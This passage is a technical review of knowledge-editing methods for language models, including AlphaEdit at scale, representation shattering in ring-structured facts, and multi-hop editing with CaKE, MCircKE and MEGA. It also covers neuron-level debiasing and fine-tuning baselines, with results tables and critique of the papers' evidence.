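AlphaEdit worked on some newer models but not others. In Qwen2.5 3B, 99.8% of the edits succeeded. In Gemma-2 2B, 45.3% did, perhaps because that model rescales a feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the actual change differs from the one the formula calculated. The rate in Phi-3 was 48.9%, but the unedited model already scored 46.4% on the same test, about what guessing would produce, so that result is weak evidence about how well AlphaEdit works.

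The original tests stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000, with these success rates on the edited prompts:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that a layer may run out of permitted directions. Each edit with a new key needs its own direction to avoid disturbing earlier edits, so a layer with 3,000 permitted directions can hold at most 3,000 fully independent edits. This would explain a decline, but not why GPT-J recovered after 5,000 more edits. All four models also did no better than coin tosses at 5,000 edits, although Llama 3 8B was still doing fairly well on other language tasks around then. The 5,000-edit test may therefore have been faulty, and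 Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real.

The decline on other tasks is better evidence of lasting damage because it was measured after every 1,000 edits. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on the MMLU exam had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and its score on the BoolQ reading questions had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026), which proposes a rival method based on fine-tuning, found serious problems with AlphaEdit after 3,000 edits. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, 80.3% of the CounterFact edits succeeded, but the model's predictions on unrelated prompts matched those of the unedited model only 15.8% of the time. Matching predictions is a harder test than checking which of two words is more likely. In Qwen2.5 7B, none of the edits succeeded. Suresh and Hariharan's good result for the smaller Qwen model came after 2,000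 edits, so the number of edits may explain part of the difference.

### How one edit can distort a ring of facts

A single edit can also do widespread damage if many facts depend on the same structure. To see how, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small two-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,048 entities, arranged in a circle in three different random orders. The facts gave each entity's neighbours up to four places away, clockwise and anticlockwise, in each order, such as that entity 567 comes one place clockwise from entity 1154.

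The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the circle. It did about as well on facts that the researchers had left out of training but that followed from others, for example by reversing a step. Its activations formed a ring with the entities in the right order, which explains how it could infer these facts. A model with such a ring doesn't need to store every fact separately, since an entity's position determines all of its neighbours.

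The researchers then used ROME to replace the object of one fact with an entity one to four places further along. To measure the distortion, they computed the distance between the activations of every pair of entities, before the edit (the matrix $D_\varnothing$) and after it ($D_*$), and took

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing\rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing\rVert_F}.$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Rotating or shifting the whole ring leaves $R$ at zero because the distances stay the same, but $R$ rises if two entities swap places. The accuracy figures are for facts about a circle that the edit was not supposed to change.

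| Places between old and new object | Distortion $R$ | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | −1.9 points |
| 2 | 20.84 | −66.7 points |
| 3 | 25.32 | −75.5 points |
| 4 | 27.28 | −75.4 points |

Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. It also occurred when they corrected facts the model had learned wrongly, and these corrections lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across them, the distortion accounted for 90.5% of the variation in accuracy loss. Distortion also grew with distance for the other editing methods they tested, including AlphaEdit.

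The formula for a rank-one update shows why a ring is so vulnerable. Suppose the keys are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. An entity at angle $\theta$ from the edited one then receives a share $s(x) = \cos\theta$ of the edit. On a ring of 2,048 entities, one that is ten places away receives 99.95% of the edit, and the one on the opposite side receives −100%, so the edit pushes it in the opposite direction. The edit stretches or squeezes the whole ring, and writing a longer vector distorts it more. Real keys also contain information that distinguishes neighbours, which lowers these shares, but any part that the entities have in common will spread the edit.

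The distance round the ring doesn't fully explain the damage, though. Points four places apart on a ring of 2,048 are separated by only 0.012 of the radius, so a shift of that size would barely deform the circle. But ROME optimizes the new value until the model gives the new object a high probability, rather than looking for the smallest shift along the ring, so the resulting vector may be much longer. Large updates in general might therefore cause the distortion, in which case they would also harm facts unrelated to a ring. Comparing updates of equal length for near and distant objects would help to separate the two explanations.

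Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B, whose activations place the months on a circle. They used MEMIT to make 36 changes to calendar facts, such as which month comes eight months after January. The edits changed the correct answer, September, to August, July or June. The further the edits moved the answers, the more the circle lost its shape and the worse the model did on a general reasoning exam. Every version received the same number of edits, so the number alone can't explain the difference. Nishi and colleagues attribute the wider damage to the way models compress their knowledge, with unrelated facts sharing the same directions in a layer. If they are right, an edit confined to one layer still affects every fact that uses those directions.

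## Editing attention and feed-forward layers together

After an edit to one feed-forward layer, a model can answer a direct question correctly and still fail on a longer one. One explanation is that the model passes a fact from token to token and from layer to layer by a route that depends on the question. If so, an edit would have to change the route as well as the stored fact. Some methods try to do this by training many layers at once, and others by shifting the output of attention while the model runs.

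### The route of a two-step question

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts such as "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is". The model has to get from Mathews to the United States, and from there to Washington. According to the paper, early layers work out "United States" at the end of the phrase about Mathews's country. Attention in the middle layers copies this to the end of the prompt, along with the information that the answer should be a capital. Later layers then look up the capital.

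A test of this account used questions such as one about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and replaced the representation of France at the end of the prompt with one of China. Replacing the country changed the answer as expected in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing the relation, for example "currency" with "capital", worked in only about 55% of cases in both models, so the account fits the country better than the relation.

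Unedited models also fail at two-step questions. Yao and colleagues collected cases in which Llama 3 knew both facts but failed to combine them. Where the model never used the second fact successfully in any two-step question, they detected the intermediate country at the end of the prompt only 18% of the time, compared with 68% for questions it answered correctly. When the country did appear there, it first appeared at layer 21 of 32 on average, compared with layer 13 for correctly answered questions, which left few layers for the second lookup. Copying the activation from the end of the first phrase to the end of the prompt repaired many of these failures.

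The same timing problem affects edits. As with the edit to Sunak's wife, a ROME edit to the capital of the United States can fail to change the answer to the question about Mathews, because the model retrieves the country only after the edited layer. WISE has the opposite problem because it adds new weights to a late layer. If the edit changes Mathews's citizenship, the model may have already retrieved the old country before it reaches those weights. The table shows accuracy on multi-hop questions, depending on which fact in the chain the edit changed.

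| Method and model | First fact edited | Second fact edited |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 16.7% | 7.8% |
| WISE, Llama 3 8B | 49.9% | 67.4% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| WISE, Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% | 33.6% |

All four comparisons go in the expected direction. But ROME also does badly on the first fact, where its timing should be right, so timing can't be the only problem. The value ROME writes may also be a poor input for another lookup.

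### Training on text that uses the new fact

CaKE trains the model on short texts in which it has to use the new fact. Suppose the edit makes a person a citizen of Japan instead of Switzerland. Some texts state this in different words, and others are puzzles. In one puzzle, three people wear different colors, this person wears green, and the model has to give the citizenship of the person in green. It has to work out who that is before it can retrieve "Japan", so it needs the new fact in its later layers. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to give the page that shows the person's country. It has to retrieve "Japan" early enough to use it for a second step.

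The colors and page numbers are arbitrary, so the puzzles don't reveal the answers to the test questions. Yao and colleagues wrote templates for each type of relation and had another language model turn them into puzzles. Generating the text for the whole dataset cost about $20.

CaKE then trains the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that freezes each weight matrix and trains a low-rank matrix to add to it. CaKE adds these matrices in every layer, but only to the feed-forward weights, so it affects attention only by changing the attention heads' inputs. The table shows accuracy on the multi-hop questions of MQuAKE, which chain edited and unedited facts.

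| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 17.6% | 10.7% | – |
| IFMET | 23.2% | 25.7% | – |
| LoRA on the plain fact | 27.6% | 24.9% | 53.2% |
| CaKE | 57.3% | 61.4% | 65.4% |

IFMET rewrites feed-forward weights in both early and late layers, which should avoid the timing problem. Yao and colleagues had to reimplement it, and their version still did much worse than CaKE. The comparison with LoRA suggests that the training text matters a great deal, since the puzzles added about 30 percentage points in the small Llama model and 12 in the large one.

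The puzzles may help simply by familiarising the model with phrases that can also occur in multi-hop questions, rather than by building a route. One such phrase is "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. A model that has practised retrieving "Japan" from this phrase has already learned to answer half of a multi-hop question that contains it. Testing only on questions that describe the relation in unfamiliar words would show how much this familiarity helps.

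### Finding the connections first

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, try to find the route through the model before changing it. Their method, MCircKE, starts with a multi-hop prompt, such as one about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship (Portugal). A second prompt replaces Santos with Lionel Messi, so the structure stays the same but the answer changes to Argentina's head of state.

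The method then scores every connection through which one component's output reaches another component. If $x_e$ is the signal on connection $e$ and $\mathcal L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the answer, the score is

$$\phi(e) \approx \left(x_e^{\text{Santos}} - x_e^{\text{Messi}}\right)\cdot\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial x_e}\bigg|_{k/5}.$$

The bracket is the difference in the signal between the prompts. The sum measures how much a small change in the signal matters at five points from the Messi prompt to the Santos prompt. Suppose the signal is 2 for Santos and 0 for Messi, and the derivatives at the five points are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Their average is 0.26, so the score is 2 × 0.26 = 0.52. A method that used only the derivative at the Santos prompt would score the connection 0 and miss it.

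MCircKE keeps the connections with the largest scores in absolute value, 4,000 in GPT-2 Large and 10,000 in GPT-2 XL. It then trains low-rank changes to the weight matrices these connections join, in both attention and feed-forward layers, and freezes the rest. Each matrix $W$ becomes $W + \tfrac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where the rank $r$ is 32 and the scale $\alpha$ is 8. For a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix, this trains about 100,000 numbers instead of 2.56 million. The training text states only the new fact, without any puzzles.

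Zhao and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 Large that partly match Yao and colleagues' account. After altering the subject, Zhao and colleagues restored the output of one attention head at a time. Of the 54 heads with a noticeable effect, 14 mainly helped to recover the intermediate answer (median layer 23 of 36) and 9 mainly helped to recover the final answer (median layer 31). The other 31 helped with both, so the two steps are not handled by entirely separate components.

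The table compares the methods on single facts and multi-hop questions.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, single | GPT-2 XL, multi-hop | Qwen2.5 7B, single | Qwen2.5 7B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 52.9% | 25.6% | 35.9% | 31.2% |
| ROME | 61.5% | 12.5% | 85.8% | 39.0% |
| CaKE | 76.7% | 40.5% | 84.5% | 35.4% |
| MCircKE | 73.9% | 49.0% | 87.9% | 46.2% |

MCircKE has the best multi-hop score in both models. In GPT-J its lead over CaKE is smaller, at 59.3% to 56.3%. The Qwen results differ sharply from those of Yao and colleagues, who reported 63.1% for CaKE and 8.8% for ROME on the same version of MQuAKE. They used the instruction-tuned model, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a 7-point lead over ROME is weak evidence for editing circuits when two groups got opposite results on whether ROME or CaKE is better.

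### What the random circuit can rule out

Zhao and colleagues also trained other parts of GPT-2 Large on 1,000 cases, to check whether the choice of connections matters.

| Part trained | Single facts | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| All feed-forward layers | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random connections | 26.4% | 15.1% |
| MCircKE's circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |

Training the whole model instead of only the feed-forward layers added 13 points on multi-hop questions but less than 3 on single facts, which is the most direct evidence here for training the attention layers too. Restricting the training to the chosen circuit added another 28 points.

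The result for random connections is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues count the four matrices of each attention head separately, so GPT-2 Large, with 720 heads and 36 feed-forward layers, has 2,916 modules. If the random set had 4,000 connections, it had 8,000 ends and should have touched most of these modules. Training those modules should then have worked nearly as well as training the whole model, but the model learned even the edited fact in only 26.4% of cases. Some other difference in the training may therefore have lowered the random version's score, so the control doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of choosing a particular circuit.

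The size of the circuit matters. With only 100 to 300 connections, GPT-2 Large recalled about 62% of single facts but answered about a quarter of the four-hop questions. Scores levelled off beyond 2,000 connections. These results fit the idea that using a fact requires more of the network than recalling it, although a larger circuit also gives training more weights to change.

A more serious problem is that MCircKE finds its circuit with a multi-hop prompt built from the test case. The prompt doesn't include the new answer to that question, but it is used to identify which parts of the model the question relies on. ROME and CaKE were not given this information. An editor who corrects someone's citizenship wouldn't have it either, because they can't know whether a user will later ask about the country's capital, its language or its head of state.

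The hint may not be essential. Zhao and colleagues found that the 200 circuits they compared overlapped far more than random sets of components of the same size, and they suggest reusing circuits to save time. Reuse would also make the test fairer, because the circuit would then come from other questions.

The edited model may also give the new answer too readily. If the edit changes Portugal's head of state, the new name is also the right answer to the question about Santos. A model that gave this name whenever a prompt mentioned a head of state would answer correctly without reasoning. On MQuAKE's real changes, GPT-2 Large answered 98.9% of multi-hop questions correctly with MCircKE, compared with 40.3% with CaKE. To reach 98.9% by reasoning, a model with 774 million parameters would need to have stored almost every unedited fact in the chains.

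The tests of side effects would probably miss this. Zhao and colleagues report that scores on MMLU and a commonsense test changed by at most 0.24 points, but such tests include few questions about heads of state. Asking the edited model who leads Argentina would be more useful. Their analysis of activations has the same weakness. When an edit changed the first fact in a chain, the new intermediate answer rose from a median rank of 1,072 to 34 in the last layer. This could mean that the model uses the answer for the next step, or only that the edit made the word more likely in general.

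### Looking for the route after an edit

Causal tracing looks for a fact before the edit and, as Hase and colleagues showed, is a poor guide to where to edit. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, looked at what changes afterwards. For each attention and feed-forward output $c$, they computed

$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h),$$

where $h$ is the residual stream before the component adds its output and $y$ is the old or the new answer. They did this at the end of the prompt, before and after edits with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt.

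In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, successful edits promoted the new answer mostly through attention in the middle and late layers, while attention and feed-forward layers together suppressed the old answer. Only attention can carry ROME's new value from the subject's name to the end of the prompt, so attention would promote the new answer even if its weights were perfectly suited to the edit. Its role in successful edits therefore doesn't mean that an editor should change it.

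Their method, MEGA, nevertheless intervenes there, without changing any weights. For each edit, it collects activations at the end of prompts that lead to the old answer and of prompts that lead to the new one. It reduces these activations to 512 dimensions and fits a linear map from the old-answer set to the new-answer set. While the model runs, MEGA changes the attention output in a range of layers (13 to 31 in LLaMA-2 7B) to move the residual stream to the map's output. A detector measures how far a prompt is from the edit and turns the steering off if the distance is too large.

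The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for 120 CounterFact edits in LLaMA-2 7B. In the last two tests, the prompt includes the new answer followed by an objection to it. SAKE, an earlier steering method, uses the same detector but changes only the last layer.

| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Unrelated facts | Doubt | Stronger doubt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
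| In-context editing | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| SAKE | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| MEGA | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Nearly all of MEGA's lead over ROME comes from the tests with doubt. On the other three tests, MEGA averages 0.93 and ROME 0.91. A method that recognizes the prompt and then pushes the final token towards the same answer each time can easily resist doubt, while ROME's signal has to compete with all the text after the subject's name.

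Cao and colleagues don't report a run without the detector, but their results suggest that it accounts for much of the method's performance. In LLaMA-2, the score on unrelated facts was 0.888 for both ranges of layers they tried, whether they steered attention, feed-forward outputs or the whole residual stream. The detector is the obvious feature these runs shared. SAKE's average was 0.91, which leaves a difference of only 0.04 that the choice of layers and components could explain. In-context editing scores low on unrelated facts because it shows the model the new fact even when the question is about something else, so a detector would probably help it even more.

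However, it does matter where MEGA steers. In GPT-2 XL, steering only attention outputs worked well in layers 15 to 40, where it averaged 0.93, but not in layers 0 to 25, where it averaged 0.54. Steering feed-forward outputs never got above 0.29. This supports the idea that the fact reaches the end of the prompt through attention. But MEGA's main version can write whatever is needed to move the whole residual stream, and it worked as well in layers 31 to 47 as in layers 15 to 40. Its success is therefore poor evidence that attribution had found one special region.

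On RippleEdits, which tests facts related to the edited one, MEGA averaged 0.42 in LLaMA-2 and ROME averaged 0.50. MEGA scored lower on the edited prompt (0.82, compared with 0.99 for ROME) and damaged more of the other facts about the subject (0.33 stayed correct, compared with 0.53 for ROME). It did better only when the question described the subject without naming it, scoring 0.25 to ROME's 0.04. ROME works only when the prompt names the subject, while MEGA acts at the end of any prompt that the detector accepts. In GPT-2 XL, MEGA had the higher average, 0.50 to ROME's 0.40. Neither result is very reliable, because the tests used only 120 edits, and some used fewer.

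### Waiting until the model has read the relation

A smaller change to ROME is to edit at a later token. After ROME changes Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, GPT-2 XL also outputs that he plays for Shanghai Shenhua. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute this error to editing at a position where the model has not yet processed the relation. Their method, RETS, still rewrites one feed-forward layer, but at the last token of the relation and deeper in the model, in layer 36 of GPT-2 XL instead of layer 18.

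This creates the opposite problem. The key now contains a lot of information about the relation and less about the subject, so the edit also affects the model's answers about other people's native languages. To counter this, RETS collects the keys $K_s$ from prompts with the same relation but other subjects. It then replaces $C$ in ROME's formula with $C + K_sK_s^\top$, so the update avoids directions that these keys share. The table shows the results for 2,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J.

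| Method | Rewordings | Nearby subjects | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| RETS | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| RETS without the extra keys | 82.0% | 23.7% | 90.7% |

RETS protects many more facts about Messi, but it loses a quarter of the rewordings and more of the facts about nearby subjects. The measured fluency of the model's text also fell from 620.5 to 542.4. The average of the four main scores, including efficacy, was about the same for both methods. An edit at a single token seems to replace one kind of error with another, depending on what text the model has processed by then. ALOE, which also takes its key from the full request, was similarly weak on rewordings.

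### Bias in attention and in the last layer

In *I CAN DEBIAS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of attention that help a model avoid stereotypes. They used questions from BBQ. In one, Daniel and Susan both got difficult math questions in a job interview, and the model has to say who is good at math. It should reply that it can't tell. For each social category, they took ten questions with biased answers and ten with unbiased ones.

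They treated each column of the query, key and value matrices as a neuron. The query and key matrices determine where a head attends, and the value matrix determines what it copies. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the layer's output changed. They then selected neurons whose effect was similar across questions with the same outcome but differed between biased and unbiased answers. These neurons made up less than 2% of the model's parameters and were mostly in the query and value matrices of later layers.

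Switching off these neurons lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy on new questions from 70.9% to 4.7%, while switching off random neurons with the same distribution over layers and matrices lowered it only to 63.0%. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 2.3%. Guessing among three answers would give about 33%, so the models had almost stopped choosing "can't answer" rather than answering at random. Some of these neurons may therefore help the models recognize missing information or choose that option, rather than resist stereotypes in particular.

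Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned only these neurons and report that the models became fairer without losing general ability. The improvement carried over to open-ended answers, where ordinary fine-tuning made the results 1.4% to 4.5% worse. They searched only the attention matrices, because earlier work had located bias there. Their results therefore show that attention matters for these answers, but they don't show that feed-forward layers matter less.

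Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BI-DIRECTIONAL BIAS ATTRIBUTION*, do the reverse and change a single place at the very end of the model. They first look for words that make it predict one group with confidence, such as "nurturing" for gender. They measure this with the entropy $H$ of the model's probabilities for the groups, which is 0.69 for a 50–50 split and 0.33 for 90–10. Then they score each coordinate $h_j$ of the activation that enters the final output matrix:

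$$\text{score}(h_j) = \bar h_j\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,(1/H)}{\partial h_j}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\bar h_j$ is the coordinate's ordinary value, and $\alpha$ scales the coordinate from zero to that value. A coordinate with a high score makes the model more certain of one group. The method sets the highest-scoring coordinates to a constant.

Lin and colleagues report less bias in three language models with little loss of performance. Their method avoids one of the main problems with editing a single layer, because no later layer can add the bias back. It selects coordinates by their effect on the output, so it can be used without knowing where the bias arose. It can reduce bias in the output, but the model's earlier layers process gender as before.

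### Fine-tuning and prompting as rivals

CaKE and MCircKE are both forms of fine-tuning, so a fair test of their special features must compare them with a strong ordinary fine-tuning baseline. The baselines in these studies look weak. LoRA recalled only 52.9% of the edited facts in GPT-2 XL, and fine-tuning in Cao and colleagues' tests succeeded on 45% of edited prompts in LLaMA-2. But Meng and colleagues had reached 100% on edited prompts by fine-tuning one layer of GPT-2 XL. If a model fails to learn the sentence it is trained on, the learning rate is probably wrong or there are too few training steps, so such failures provide little evidence of how well fine-tuning can handle multi-hop questions.

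Plain LoRA also did much better in a larger model. Llama 3 70B correctly answered 90.6% of the multi-hop questions about real changes when edited with LoRA, compared with 94.6% when edited with CaKE. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, a form of fine-tuning also did much better than the other methods after 1,000 successive edits. MCircKE and MEGA have been tried only on one edit at a time, so nobody knows whether successive edits would interfere with each other more when each changes many layers than when each changes one.

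The evidence about prompting is contradictory. Cohen and colleagues found that stating the new fact after "Imagine that" beat ROME by 29 points on related facts in LLaMA. In Cao and colleagues' tests, in-context editing scored 0.06 on questions that continue from the new object and 0.05 on other names for the subject. Their version put sixteen worked examples before the question and left 86% of the other facts about the subject intact, so the examples may have led the model to use the new fact only when the wording matched closely.

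Yao and colleagues tested MeLLo, the prompting method from *MQuAKE*. With Llama 3 70B, it answered 6.4% of the main multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 38.9% for the much older GPT-J on an earlier version of the test. Yao and colleagues say the models had trouble following the method's format, so the low score more likely reflects the prompt than a limit of prompting in general.

With prompting, the system has to find the relevant facts for every question, and the text takes up space in the prompt each time. Models also almost completely stopped giving the new answer when a prompt disputed it. But for a few hundred corrections, a list of facts is easy to inspect and undo, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

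All of CaKE's tests require an immediate answer, but many current models reason in writing before they answer. The failures that CaKE and MCircKE were built to fix may matter less for these models. Writing out the steps had already helped ROME in *MQuAKE*, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the necessary circuit much simpler, though the written steps can still be inconsistent.

### Circuit, weights or training text

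Zhao and colleagues also trained MCircKE on CaKE's puzzles. This makes it possible to compare the effects of the text and the circuit in GPT-2 XL, with accuracy on multi-hop questions:

| Training text | Without a chosen circuit | Chosen circuit |
|---|---|---|
| New fact only | 25.6% (LoRA) | 49.0% |
| CaKE's puzzles | 40.5% (CaKE) | 49.4% |

The puzzles alone added 15 points and the circuit alone added 23, but together they added only 24. In GPT-2 Large, adding the puzzles to the circuit even lowered accuracy from 50.4% to 47.3%. The two remedies seem to overlap. They may both help the model use the new fact in a second step, or both may be limited by GPT-2 not knowing the other facts in a chain, which no edit can supply.

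The puzzles did change which questions the model got right. With the circuit in GPT-2 XL, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from 64.8% to 58.1%, while accuracy on four-hop questions rose from 45.5% to 53.2%. The puzzles often require answers other than the new object, such as a page number. If some of MCircKE's correct two-hop answers come from repeating the new object, the puzzles would reduce that repetition, which would be consistent with the drop.

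The number of trainable weights is the least likely explanation, because training all of GPT-2 Large worked worse than training only the circuit. That result also depends on whether Zhao and colleagues chose good settings for the larger run. Better training text is the best-supported explanation, because CaKE improved on LoRA in models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B without using the test questions. The circuit's contribution will remain uncertain until someone finds the circuit using one question about a fact, tests the edit on a different question about that fact, and compares the result with a LoRA run that reliably learns the new fact.
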